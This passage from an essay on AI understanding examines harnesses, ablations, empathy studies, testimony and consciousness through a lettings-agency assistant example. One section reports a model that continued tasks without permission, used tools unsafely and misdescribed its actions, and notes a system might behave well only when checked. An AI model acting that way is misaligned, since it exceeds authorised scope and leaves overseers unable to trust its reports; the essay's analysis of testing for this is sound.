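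| Distributed | Do GPT-4 and that person, as a unit, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

The answer can change from row to row. A trial of one assistant can't establish what language models in general understand, and a result for a trained model may no longer hold once the supplier replaces it. The last two rows are harder to tell apart because they involve the same parts and so have the same score. Suppose a person breaks a logic problem into six easy steps and GPT-4 does each one correctly. The pair has solved the problem, but choosing the steps may have been the hard part. To find out whether the success was due to GPT-4, a tester could let it choose the steps, or replace its helper with someone who knows no logic.

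Chen and colleagues add that many products sold as a single model actually send queries to several. Suppose a supplier sends four leases in five to a cheap model that is 90% accurate, and the rest to a better one that is 99% accurate. A trial would show an accuracy of about 92%, which is not the accuracy of either model. That figure would no longer be accurate for the product either if the supplier changed the proportions to save money. Chen and colleagues suggest that when outsiders can't see such arrangements, they may have to ask about understanding at whatever level they can examine. For the agency, that level is the product.

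### The model and the system around it

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) explains that the name "large language model" causes trouble here because people use it both for the trained network and for the chatbot built around it. He imagines asking a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda. The question alone might continue in many ways, so the surrounding software adds hidden text before it. This text introduces a conversation with a "clever and knowledgeable AI agent" and gives a couple of sample questions and answers. The most likely continuation is then an answer, "Burundi".

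Shanahan argues that saying the bare network knows where Burundi is would be a category mistake. At most, it knows that the word "Burundi" is likely to come next. Knowing which word comes next is different from knowing a fact, since "little" predictably follows "Twinkle, twinkle" even though "twinkle twinkle little" states no fact. The whole chatbot is at least the right kind of thing to have beliefs, but he thinks a simple one has none, because it can't compare what it says with the world and change its mind. A system that regularly consulted a source such as Wikipedia and corrected itself would be a better candidate. Any beliefs would belong to the whole system, since the network inside would still only be predicting text.

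Shanahan's example of a system with more contact with the world is SayCan, a robot that does household jobs. If a user asks it to clear up a spill, a language model rates how useful various actions would be, such as finding a sponge, without taking into account whether there is a sponge in the room. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to estimate which actions are feasible, and the robot combines the two ratings to choose what to do. Its choice reflects both what usually helps with spills and what is feasible, though neither component assesses both. Shanahan is still reluctant to say that the robot really understands the situation, partly because it can do so few things.

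It now looks too strong to say, as Shanahan does, that the mechanisms inside a bare model cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether its sentences are true. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board tracked where the discs were, and Anthropic found a circuit in Claude that helped determine whether it answered a question or admitted ignorance. Shanahan also thinks that later training on human ratings only slightly disturbs a model of how people write. Lin disagrees, arguing that this training adds new regularities to the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

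The contrast between model and system holds whether or not that claim is true, because even a model with excellent internal representations can't find out by itself that a landlord changed the notice period last week. Lin shows how people overlook this contrast when they write rules. Two academic publishers, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, warn authors that some language models give an incomplete picture because their training data stop at a certain date. A model working from memory has this problem, but a system that searches current sources may not. Lin would have the publishers ask whether the particular system looks things up and how anyone verifies its key claims.

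Knowing how a part works can also be evidence about the whole. Shanahan says we can trust a theorem prover because the steps of its computation mirror the steps of a valid argument. He adds that engineers could place a language model inside an algorithm with the same property. The agency's supplier could do something similar on a small scale by having the model extract "60 days, expiring at the end of a month" and an ordinary program work out the date. The assistant would then stop making arithmetic mistakes, although the model itself would be no better at arithmetic.

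### A notebook and a safety system

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that part of a person's mind can be outside his head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, who also wants to go, recalls the address from memory. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If she believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, then he believed it before he opened the notebook. They say this about Otto's notebook, but not about every written record, because he always has it with him, can find things in it easily, and trusts it without checking.

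One objection is that Otto has to read the notebook, so it may be a tool his mind uses rather than part of his mind. A defender can reply that Inga's stored memory wouldn't do anything without the rest of her brain either. The systems reply to Searle raises the same difficulty, since it attributes understanding to the man and his rulebook together.

Zhang and colleagues leave open where the mind stops. They describe Alice, who has a mnemonic for physics in her head, and David, who has one in a notebook. Depending on the context, we can assess the understanding of Alice with or without her memory, or of David with or without his notebook. An examiner who bans notes is assessing David without the notebook, but his employer is probably assessing him with it, since he will have it at work.

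This seems the right approach for the agency, which should test the assistant with whatever it will have in use. The agency should still check the assistant's stored leases against the conditions on Otto's notebook, including whether the store is always available and whether the search tool finds the right clause. The condition about trust works less well for an assistant. Otto wrote his notes himself, but a search tool may return last year's lease, and an assistant that automatically accepted it would report the old notice period.

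Zhang and colleagues' driver Bob is safe only when his car's safety system prompts him. His case is harder than Otto's because the safety system supplies judgement as well as facts. Zhang and colleagues accept three descriptions: Bob drives well by using the safety system and the car, the safety system drives well by using Bob and the car, and the car goes safely by using Bob and the safety system. The third sounds strange, they suggest, because Bob could drive other cars with other safety systems, and the safety system could work with other drivers, but there is less reason to think that this car would be safe with a different driver and system.

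So the descriptions imply different predictions, and a tester can check them by swapping parts. She could put Bob in a car with another make of safety system, and put another driver who doesn't understand safe driving in Bob's car. If every such driver does well with every make, most of the knowledge about safety is probably in the systems. If Bob does well only with his own system, the two may have adapted to each other, and his good record would be poor evidence of how either would perform when paired with a different driver or system.

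Zhang and colleagues define a catalyst as anything that improves a subject's outputs in the view of whoever is judging them. A search tool and the clauses it returns to a language model are both catalysts. The definition is so broad that a tidy office can be a catalyst for the people who work in it, and even gravity can, since they couldn't work without it. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and say only that some catalysts are more useful to notice than others. On this view, researchers who disable a part in an ablation are treating it as a catalyst inside the system and measuring its effect.

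### Literate machines

In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) proposes a standard that suits whole systems better than bare models. He says machines must be literate to match the intellectual competence of people, meaning that they must "read, assess, and write useful content with cumulative results". The language models of 2021 could learn from enormous amounts of text and write fluently, but Drexler thought they weren't literate in this sense because their outputs neither built nor communicated reliable knowledge.

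A system that builds on its own writing needs to assess that writing. Suppose each new note in a file depends on the one before, and the system introduces an error into 5% of the notes it writes. The chance that five notes in a row are all correct is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the system finds and corrects nine in ten errors before it files a note, the error rate falls to 0.5% and the chance rises to about 98%.

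Drexler wants most detailed knowledge to be stored outside the neural network. *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, his summary of the idea, mentions that large language models have memorised telephone numbers and the first 824 digits of pi. He finds it implausible that training a trillion parameters is the best way to store such things. He thinks the network should hold skills and common sense, and look up the rest in a store shared by many systems, so that a correction to the store reaches all of them.

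He expects the entries to be in a language made for machines, which he calls quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs. Each one would be a network of linked items, like Rapaport's network of concepts, but with a learned list of numbers in place of each word. Such a list can describe something like a face much more finely than a phrase can. In the abstract of his full report, *QNRs* (2021), he says that systems built this way could combine, refine and extend knowledge on a large scale. He gives the goal there as "intellectual competence" and doesn't mention understanding. In the shorter paper, better comprehension of language is a means to better search, question answering and writing assistance. Literacy is therefore a functional criterion, which a system meets by adding to knowledge, whatever goes on inside it.

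A reader of the summary objected that storing a system's knowledge in readable form won't make the system readable, because training will produce less readable representations in the unconstrained parts if they are useful. Drexler answered that a system's design affects where its knowledge ends up, and that an agent with only the resources for its own job would get any other knowledge it needed from the shared store. The objection still matters when the store is used as evidence, because the agency could read it to learn which notice periods the assistant has on file, but not what the model will do with them.

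The agency could test for literacy by having the assistant work through fifty leases and write notes. It would then give the notes to a fresh copy and compare its results on another fifty leases with those of a copy without notes. To test whether the assistant assesses what it reads, the agency could plant a few errors among older notes and see whether the assistant corrects or removes them. Without that step, something much simpler might pass, such as a weather station that adds reliable records to a file every hour but doesn't read them.

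### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of unfamiliar puzzle games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A language model needs a harness, which is software that passes it each new position, manages its memory and carries out its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

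With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation gets too long it compacts it, replacing the full record with a shorter one. ARC Prize tried both at six levels of reasoning effort:

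| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different rows, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. At the same effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 points in the first row and 45 in the third. The adapter also used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved at the same effort.

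According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare when given the same plain interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the support its maker designed for it. Neither score is for the model alone, which couldn't make a move without a harness. The Standard score also tests something close to literacy, since the model has to write notes it can use later. Astra invented a shorthand for this, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", but at maximum effort it still did much worse with its notes than with the adapter.

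The adapter contains no information about the games and doesn't solve any part of them. It gives the model a better record of what the model has already seen and done. So the higher score, 99.9%, is good evidence that Astra, given such a record, can work out games of this kind, while the 62.7% shows how much of that ability it loses when it has to rely on its own notes. Preserved reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a TNW news report, notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. There was little or no reasoning to preserve in that case, so most of the gain presumably came from how the adapter handled the conversation.

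ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where patrols would go. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human participants had no such help. That is fair when comparing Astra with people, but Astra wrote the programs itself, so, unlike tools supplied by a programmer, they are also evidence of what it had worked out about the game.

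*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" in a sentence that doesn't name the harness. According to TNW, many reports then compared this figure with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Lin's advice would have prevented the mistake. He recommends that any claim about a capability name the software around the model, its tools, and the rule for picking words from the model's probabilities.

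### Taking parts away

ARC Prize compared two complete harnesses. To find out what a single part contributes, a tester can switch it off. Imagine that the agency gives its assistant 100 tasks and tries every combination that includes the model:

| Parts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 50 |
| Model and checker | 55 |
| Model and search | 70 |
| Model, search and checker | 90 |

The checker adds 5 tasks when there is no search tool and 20 when there is one. This makes sense if the checker compares dates with clauses, because without search it seldom has the right clause. Search similarly adds 20 tasks without the checker and 35 with it. So neither part contributes a fixed number of tasks.

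The full assistant solves 40 more tasks than the model alone, but two ways of dividing the credit between search and the checker don't add up to 40. If each component is credited with the tasks it adds to the model by itself, search gets 20 and the checker gets 5, which leaves 15 tasks unassigned. If each is credited with the tasks the full assistant loses without it, search gets 35 and the checker gets 20, for a total of 55.

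The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, avoids this by averaging a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Search then gets (20 + 35)/2 = 27.5 tasks and the checker gets (5 + 20)/2 = 12.5, which add up to 40. But this assumes the model is always present. If the model can also be missing, and nothing works without it, the same method divides all 90 tasks and gives 67.5 to the model, 15 to search and 7.5 to the checker. The credit for search has almost halved although no part has changed. The averages don't show where the assistant's understanding is, though they may be a fair way to split a bill between suppliers.

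Based on the four scores, the agency should expect 55 tasks in 100 on a day when the search tool is unavailable, a figure it could not get by subtracting a fixed share from 90. If it can afford only one addition to the model, it should buy search. Testing the checker with the model alone would have been misleading, because the gain of 5 tasks hardly seems worth paying for.

Small differences can arise by chance. Suppose the checker, working without search, corrected five answers and spoiled none. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, all five would go the same way about one time in sixteen. The agency should repeat the comparison on more tasks before relying on the result.

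Switching off a part can also do unintended damage. If the model's instructions still include "use the clauses below" when there are none, the model may invent some, and the score will understate what it can do unaided. The agency should rewrite the instructions for each combination. It could also replace a part with something better instead of removing it, such as a clerk who hands the model the right clause every time. If the full assistant's score then rose from 90 to 98, most of its errors would have come from the search tool.

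Even a careful ablation shows only what the performance depends on, which can include components that don't understand the task. For example, unplugging the computer would reduce the score to zero because every component needs electricity to run.

### What would count in favour of the whole

A high total score on familiar tasks is weak evidence that a combination of parts understands anything, because its designers may have put the parts together specifically for those tasks. Transfer to new tasks is better evidence. For example, the agency could take an assistant set up to report notice dates and ask it which of two leases would let a tenant leave sooner. ARC-AGI-3 tests transfer by making every game new to the player, although ARC Prize points out that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Shanahan describes a failure of transfer in which a system that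 handles pictures reports a dog in a photograph because there is a kennel. Testers could expose this with a few photographs of empty kennels.

Correcting errors is another good sign, particularly when no person points them out. In the maze game, one of Astra's programs compared its predictions with what happened, which was necessary for noticing that its picture of the game was wrong. A tester can create an error to correct by making one part fail, for example by having the search tool return the break clause instead of the notice clause. A good assistant would notice that the passage doesn't answer the question and search again.

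The assistant should also handle conflicting sources sensibly. Lin distinguishes between information held in the model's weights, in the text currently in front of it, and in separate stores. Each might contain a different notice period. The model may have learned in training that two months is usual, the lease in front of it may specify 60 days, and the agency's records may include a signed amendment that specifies 90. The assistant should follow the amendment, but not an email in which the landlord merely says he would prefer 120. If nothing shows which of two documents is in force, the assistant should say so.

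The test cases have to be varied enough that a simple rule can't score well. Suppose 40 of them contain a conflict, and the later document is right in 30. An assistant that always followed the later document would score 75% without weighing anything. If the later document is right in only half the cases, that rule scores 50%, and a higher score means the assistant is responding to something other than the date.

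Finally, a competence is more secure if it survives replacing one part with another of similar quality. If the agency changes to another good search tool and the assistant still solves 88 tasks, the competence doesn't depend on the quirks of one product. If it solves only 60, the parts depended on each other in unnoticed ways. Astra's scores show how much a swap can matter even when the model stays the same. A failed swap limits what the earlier results can predict, but it doesn't prove the original combination lacked understanding, since a person might also do badly with unfamiliar tools.

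### What would count against it

Contradictions between parts are among the easiest problems to detect. The assistant might tell the tenant in a letter that she can leave on 31 May while its calendar tool sets her reminder for 30 June. Each part may be working correctly with the information it has, but the two don't share a consistent view of the lease. The agency can look for such contradictions without knowing the right answers by comparing every statement the assistant makes about the same lease. This check may miss mistakes that all the parts share.

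Contradictions often begin when one step fails to pass on information that another step needs. OpenAI measured the effect of such losses in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor result to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to reinterpret the game every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

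When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than the official score suggested. It also reports the score only with both changes in place, so nobody can tell what either would have done alone, as with search and the checker. But the result is a clear warning that when a system passes work between several parts, a handover can keep a decision but lose the reasons for it, and the next part may then undo the decision.

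The harness case also shows that a low score for the whole system may be poor evidence about one of its parts. A sceptic who saw only the 13.3% might have concluded that Sol couldn't learn the games, when much of the problem was that it couldn't keep what it had learned. The agency can look for lost information by adding an unusual condition to a lease, such as a requirement to send notice by registered post, and checking whether it is still there at each step.

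The hardest problem to notice is that a person using the system may be supplying the understanding herself. A clerk who has used the assistant for months may reword a tenant's muddled question before typing it in, ignore an answer that is obviously about the wrong lease, and read "two months" as "60 days" because she knows what the landlord meant. The results record 90 right answers but none of this help. To measure her contribution, the agency could log every change she makes, then rerun the trial with the questions as tenants typed them and somebody from another department reading out the answers. If the score falls to 72, tenants shouldn't use the assistant on their own.

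Such a fall would count against the claim that the assistant, an embedded system, understands leases, but not against the claim that the assistant and the clerk understand them together. An agency that makes the second claim should treat the clerk as a component and test how the score changes when she is absent.

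## When is acting like an understander not enough?

Someone deciding whom to confide in after a death, or whether it would be wrong to switch a machine off, may need to know more than how the machine will behave. The case for setting aside the question of real understanding assumes that practical decisions about a system depend only on its behavior.

### Tools, objects of study and social partners

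Chen and colleagues suggest that the kind of understanding we should want from an AI system depends on whether it is a tool, an object of study or a social partner. With tools, performance may be all that matters, which favours an ability-based account. An essay in The Conversation argues that a richer kind of understanding would make most assistants worse. A vacuum cleaner doesn't need to know why its owner wants more suction, and drivers don't want a satnav that argues about the route. An assistant that understood people as they understand each other could also resent them and refuse to work.

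A model-based account is more useful to researchers who study a system to learn from it, since they would learn more from EQUATION's formula than from LOOK-UP's list. A defender of functional criteria can reply that the system's purpose here is to teach the researchers, which can be tested, for example, by checking whether chess players improve after studying how a program chooses its moves. On this view, the program's internal structure matters because of what people can do with it.

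Chen and colleagues think that a system's history with a person, and perhaps its experience, plausibly matters more when the system is a social partner, such as a therapist, teacher or companion. One product can be both a tool and a social partner. An AI psychiatrist acts as a tool when it picks a patient's dose, which is right or wrong whatever the system feels, but the patient may also want it to understand what her anxiety is like.

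### Being understood

Several experiments have tested whether people value a comforting reply less when they think a machine wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) describes the procedure of one of them. The researchers asked 725 people to write about a recent emotional experience, and told some that an AI would reply and others that another participant would. Everyone waited 60 seconds and then read a reply written by an AI.

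People who thought the reply came from a human rated it as more empathic than people who thought it came from an AI. The two groups' average ratings differed by 0.34 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Zhao repeated the study as a class project, with a different language model and a final sample of 272 people, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

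The label seems to affect some aspects of empathy more than others. In Zhao's study, it made no clear difference to how well people thought the responder had understood their feelings, but it did affect whether they thought the responder shared those feelings and cared. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that most of the effect came from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. People may therefore be more doubtful that an AI feels anything for them than that it has understood them. But according to Scimex's news release on the research, *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, people also felt more understood when they believed a human had replied.

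Other results are less clear. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate relationship advice, half of it by humans and half by GPT-4, under labels that were often false. Their first experiment, with 641 people in the final sample, found no significant effect of the label, but 31% of the original participants had failed a question about their instructions, so the label may have been easy to miss. A second experiment, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality (an effect of 0.26) and emotional empathy (0.21), but had no significant effect on the other two kinds of empathy. GPT-4's advice got higher ratings for quality than the human advice under either label. The label may have mattered less here because these participants were judging advice meant for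 somebody else, while those in the study Zhao describes had just written about their own lives.

When people can choose between a human and an AI, they lean towards the human. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, then choose a truthfully labelled reply from a human or an AI. In three studies they chose the human 57.1%, 57.8% and 62.1% of the time. Yet the AI replies made them feel more heard, by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale when students wrote the human replies and by 0.21 points when the human replies were selected for being particularly good. People rated only the replies they had chosen, so some of the difference may be due to the situations in which they chose an AI.

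These results are mostly good news for a defender of functional criteria. If the purpose is comfort, researchers can measure comfort in a trial, and they should tell users truthfully who is replying. Labeling a reply as AI makes it less effective, but good wording can make up for this. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier study in which people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when both had accurate labels. The essay in The Conversation reports a warning from the cognitive scientist Maggie Boden that people could become deeply attached to care robots that cannot care about them. A defender can add this concern to the criteria by following users for a year instead of asking them how they feel after one reply. Rubin and colleagues' participants had only brief exchanges.

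But comfort may not be all that people want. In the study that Zhao describes, no human wrote any of the replies, so the higher ratings came from a false belief. A test that measured only feelings would therefore favour a chatbot that pretended to be a person. The defender can rule out such deception by requiring honest labels, but labels would not satisfy the widow who wants somebody who has known grief to understand hers, and who would feel cheated by a perfect imitation. She may also want this from a particular friend who knew her husband, much as the therapist's notes were about Alex and not her double. She wants something to be true of the other party, whatever effect it has on her. With that condition added, the criterion would no longer be about what the system does. The premise is therefore false for her decision about whom to call.

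The experiments don't show how common such wishes are. Someone who picks a human reply may want a real listener, or may wrongly expect the human to be more comforting.

### Taking a machine's word for it

Suppose the tenant's heating fails and she asks the assistant whether she may withhold rent. She can't check the answer herself, so she has to decide whether to take the assistant's word. Philosophers use the term "testimony" for statements from which others can learn. According to Freiman's *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024), they commonly hold that only people can give testimony. On this view, machines do not intend to inform anyone, cannot be responsible for what they say, and are not proper objects of trust.

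The tenant may still learn from the assistant. Freiman cites Elizabeth Fricker, who calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that a passenger who discovers the recording still has good reason to believe it. A speaker also doesn't always have to know what she passes on. In Jennifer Lackey's example, a teacher who believes in creationism teaches evolution accurately from books, and her pupils learn from her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes one response, that somebody earlier in the chain has to know the fact, such as the biologists who wrote the books.

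This response works when an assistant quotes a lease, because whoever drafted the lease knew what it said, but not when the assistant combines the lease, the law and the state of the boiler into a new answer. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that language models learn from human testimony but lack a testifier's standing, because no speaker takes responsibility for the new answer. Training on reliable texts supports such an answer only if the model retains the corrections people made to those texts.

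A defender can require reliability directly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes judging a model's statements by whether their confidence matches the evidence available to the model, without attributing beliefs to it. A system that announces that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, with no access to tracking data, fails this test even if the parcel arrives that day. The agency could apply the same standard by checking whether answers that the assistant marks as 90% certain are right about 90% of the time, and whether the assistant tells users when the lease doesn't contain the answer.

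A tenant who has to argue with her landlord needs more than an answer about whether she may withhold rent. She needs to understand why. *Social Epistemology*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, associates knowledge with telling people things and understanding with explaining them. A functional criterion can cover this by testing the machine's explanations, and even by testing whether tenants who have read them can answer a new question on their own.

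Responsibility for mistakes is harder to test. Freiman quotes Sanford Goldberg's remark that when a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, but not the computer. Suppose two suppliers sell the same assistant, and one will compensate tenants for bad advice while the other disclaims all liability. The tenant has good reason to prefer the first, although both assistants will give her the same answers. The defender can add the supplier's promise to the description of what the tenant needs, but testing the assistant can't show that anyone has made that promise.

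So this decision also depends on more than what the system will do, but real understanding would not help here either. The tenant would be just as exposed with an assistant that truly understood housing law if the company selling it accepted no liability.

Warning tenants to check every answer may not solve the problem. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people by default treat chatbots much as they treat human informants, arguing with them, citing them and getting frustrated by evasive answers. The conversational design encourages this. A company that supplies an adviser and calls it a mere tool should therefore test how tenants use its answers, and decide in advance who will pay when a tenant relies on a wrong one.

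### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model that played the ARC-AGI-3 games. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately.

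These reports don't establish whether Astra understood its limits. It might have misread them, lost track of them during a long task, or represented them correctly and crossed them anyway. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* names misunderstood instructions and crossed boundaries as dangers of such systems, but doesn't say which happened in the tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

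A test that only records whether a system stayed within its limits can't separate these possibilities. Let *c* be the share of tasks in which the system correctly identifies the limit, *k* the share of those in which it also keeps to it, and *l* the share of the remaining tasks in which it stays within the limit by luck. Then

pass rate = *ck* + (1 − *c*)*l*

If luck plays no part, a system with a pass rate of 81% could be identifying the limit every time and keeping to it 81% of the time. It could also be identifying the limit 81% of the time and always keeping to it in those cases, or identifying it 90% of the time and keeping to it in 90% of those cases.

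The lettings agency can separate comprehension from compliance by testing both on the same tasks. Suppose it gives its assistant 100 jobs with various limits, such as drafting a notice but not sending it until the tenant approves. In a separate query, it asks which actions the assistant may take. It then checks the system's logs to see what the assistant did, since the assistant's own report might be wrong. The results might look like this:

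| | Kept to the limit | Broke the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identified it correctly | 81 | 14 |
| Identified it wrongly | 1 | 4 |

In 14 of the 18 breaches, the assistant could say what the limit was when asked. Clearer instructions might have prevented the other four, but would probably have done little to prevent the 14. But a correct answer in a separate query doesn't prove that the assistant still had the limit available an hour into the job. The agency could test this by repeating the question just before the critical step. If the assistant answers correctly and sends the notice anyway, the problem is unlikely to be comprehension.

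The agency should also check what it rewards. Digital Trends reports that Astra had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that Jain described a tension between persistence and staying within scope. This doesn't show that persistence caused the breaches. But an agency that judged its assistant by the number of notices sent would have reason to expect trouble with approvals, by Goodhart's law.

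The defender's answer works well here. The purpose always went beyond understanding instructions, and a better criterion requires the system to follow them, ask when unsure and report accurately. OpenAI could decide not to release Astra based on its behaviour alone, without knowing whether it had understood anything.

The wider criterion, though, tests fitness for the job rather than understanding. An assistant that understands every limit but ignores some can be less useful than one that understands less but stops whenever it is unsure. Whoever repairs an assistant still needs to know whether it misunderstood a limit or ignored it, just as an employer would retrain a clerk who misread a rule but might discipline one who read it correctly and broke it. A system that understands its limits but doesn't reliably keep to them may also be able to tell when someone is checking. Good behaviour in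 a trial would then be weaker evidence about unsupervised work, and testers would have more reason to examine the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

### Does understanding take experience?

Sloman's remaining question, about how to treat machines, is the hardest for a functional criterion. If the contract assistant passed every test the agency could think of, that would show it was conscious only if nothing could have those abilities without experience, and none of the tests checks that. Neither passing nor failing would show that it isn't conscious, because being good at leases doesn't rule out feeling something, and a baby can be in pain even though it can't work out a notice period.

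Some philosophers think that understanding, or at least some kinds of it, requires experience. Chen and colleagues report that earlier discussions tended to dismiss this idea, but more recent ones take it more seriously because of the role of imagination. For example, a person who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth seems to understand this fact much better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Perhaps a being without conscious imagination could never understand it in that way.

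One reply is that people often feel they understand things they don't, so the feeling is a poor guide to understanding. This is a reason not to equate understanding with the feeling, but someone who emphasises imagination can accept it, because picturing the two balls is different from feeling sure. Chen and colleagues mention the better reply that experience may cause understanding without being part of it. Perhaps nobody can form an adequate internal model of love without having been in love, but the understanding consists in the resulting model.

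A defender can also test what the picture enables a person to do. The person might estimate how many Earths would fit side by side across the Sun, which is about 109, the cube root of 1,300,000. A computer can calculate this without picturing anything. If the person still has something the computer lacks, it is the experience itself, and people can disagree about whether that is part of understanding.

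Whether or not understanding requires experience, passing the agency's tests doesn't show that the assistant is conscious. If understanding does require experience, the tests haven't shown that the assistant understands, and if it doesn't, the assistant may understand leases without being conscious. Anyone who argues that the assistant passes, therefore understands, and therefore has experiences is using "understands" in two different senses.

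Asking a system whether it is conscious doesn't settle the question. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, points out that language models usually deny being conscious, may say they are conscious if told to ignore their guidelines, and often describe a human lifestyle when asked to write a diary. Such a report is evidence only if its words refer to the system's own states and those states help cause the report. Šekrst argues that models trained only to continue text fail the first condition. After further training, models' reports still vary with how someone frames the question and don't show that they depend on the model's state. The usual denials are therefore no better as evidence than the occasional claims to be conscious. There is more reason to take an assistant's word about a lease than about its feelings, because people can check its record of answers about leases against the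 leases themselves.

The defender usually says that deciding how to treat a machine is a new purpose and needs a new criterion. That criterion might be based on signs of suffering, such as whether the system gives up rewards to avoid certain states, instead of competence with leases. Such signs could be useful evidence, and a company could decide to be cautious because of them. But they would settle whether the machine suffers only if suffering consists in playing a certain functional role, which the two sides disagree about. A better description of the purpose can't resolve this, because the purpose is to avoid hurting something that can be hurt, and we don't know whether the machine can be.

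The widow's wish for a companion who has known grief might lead a company to try to build a machine that really grieves. If the company succeeded, the machine could suffer. Chen and colleagues note that pursuing this kind of machine understanding raises the question of what we would owe to sentient machines. The company would have to consider whether it was acceptable to make something grieve so that a customer could feel understood.
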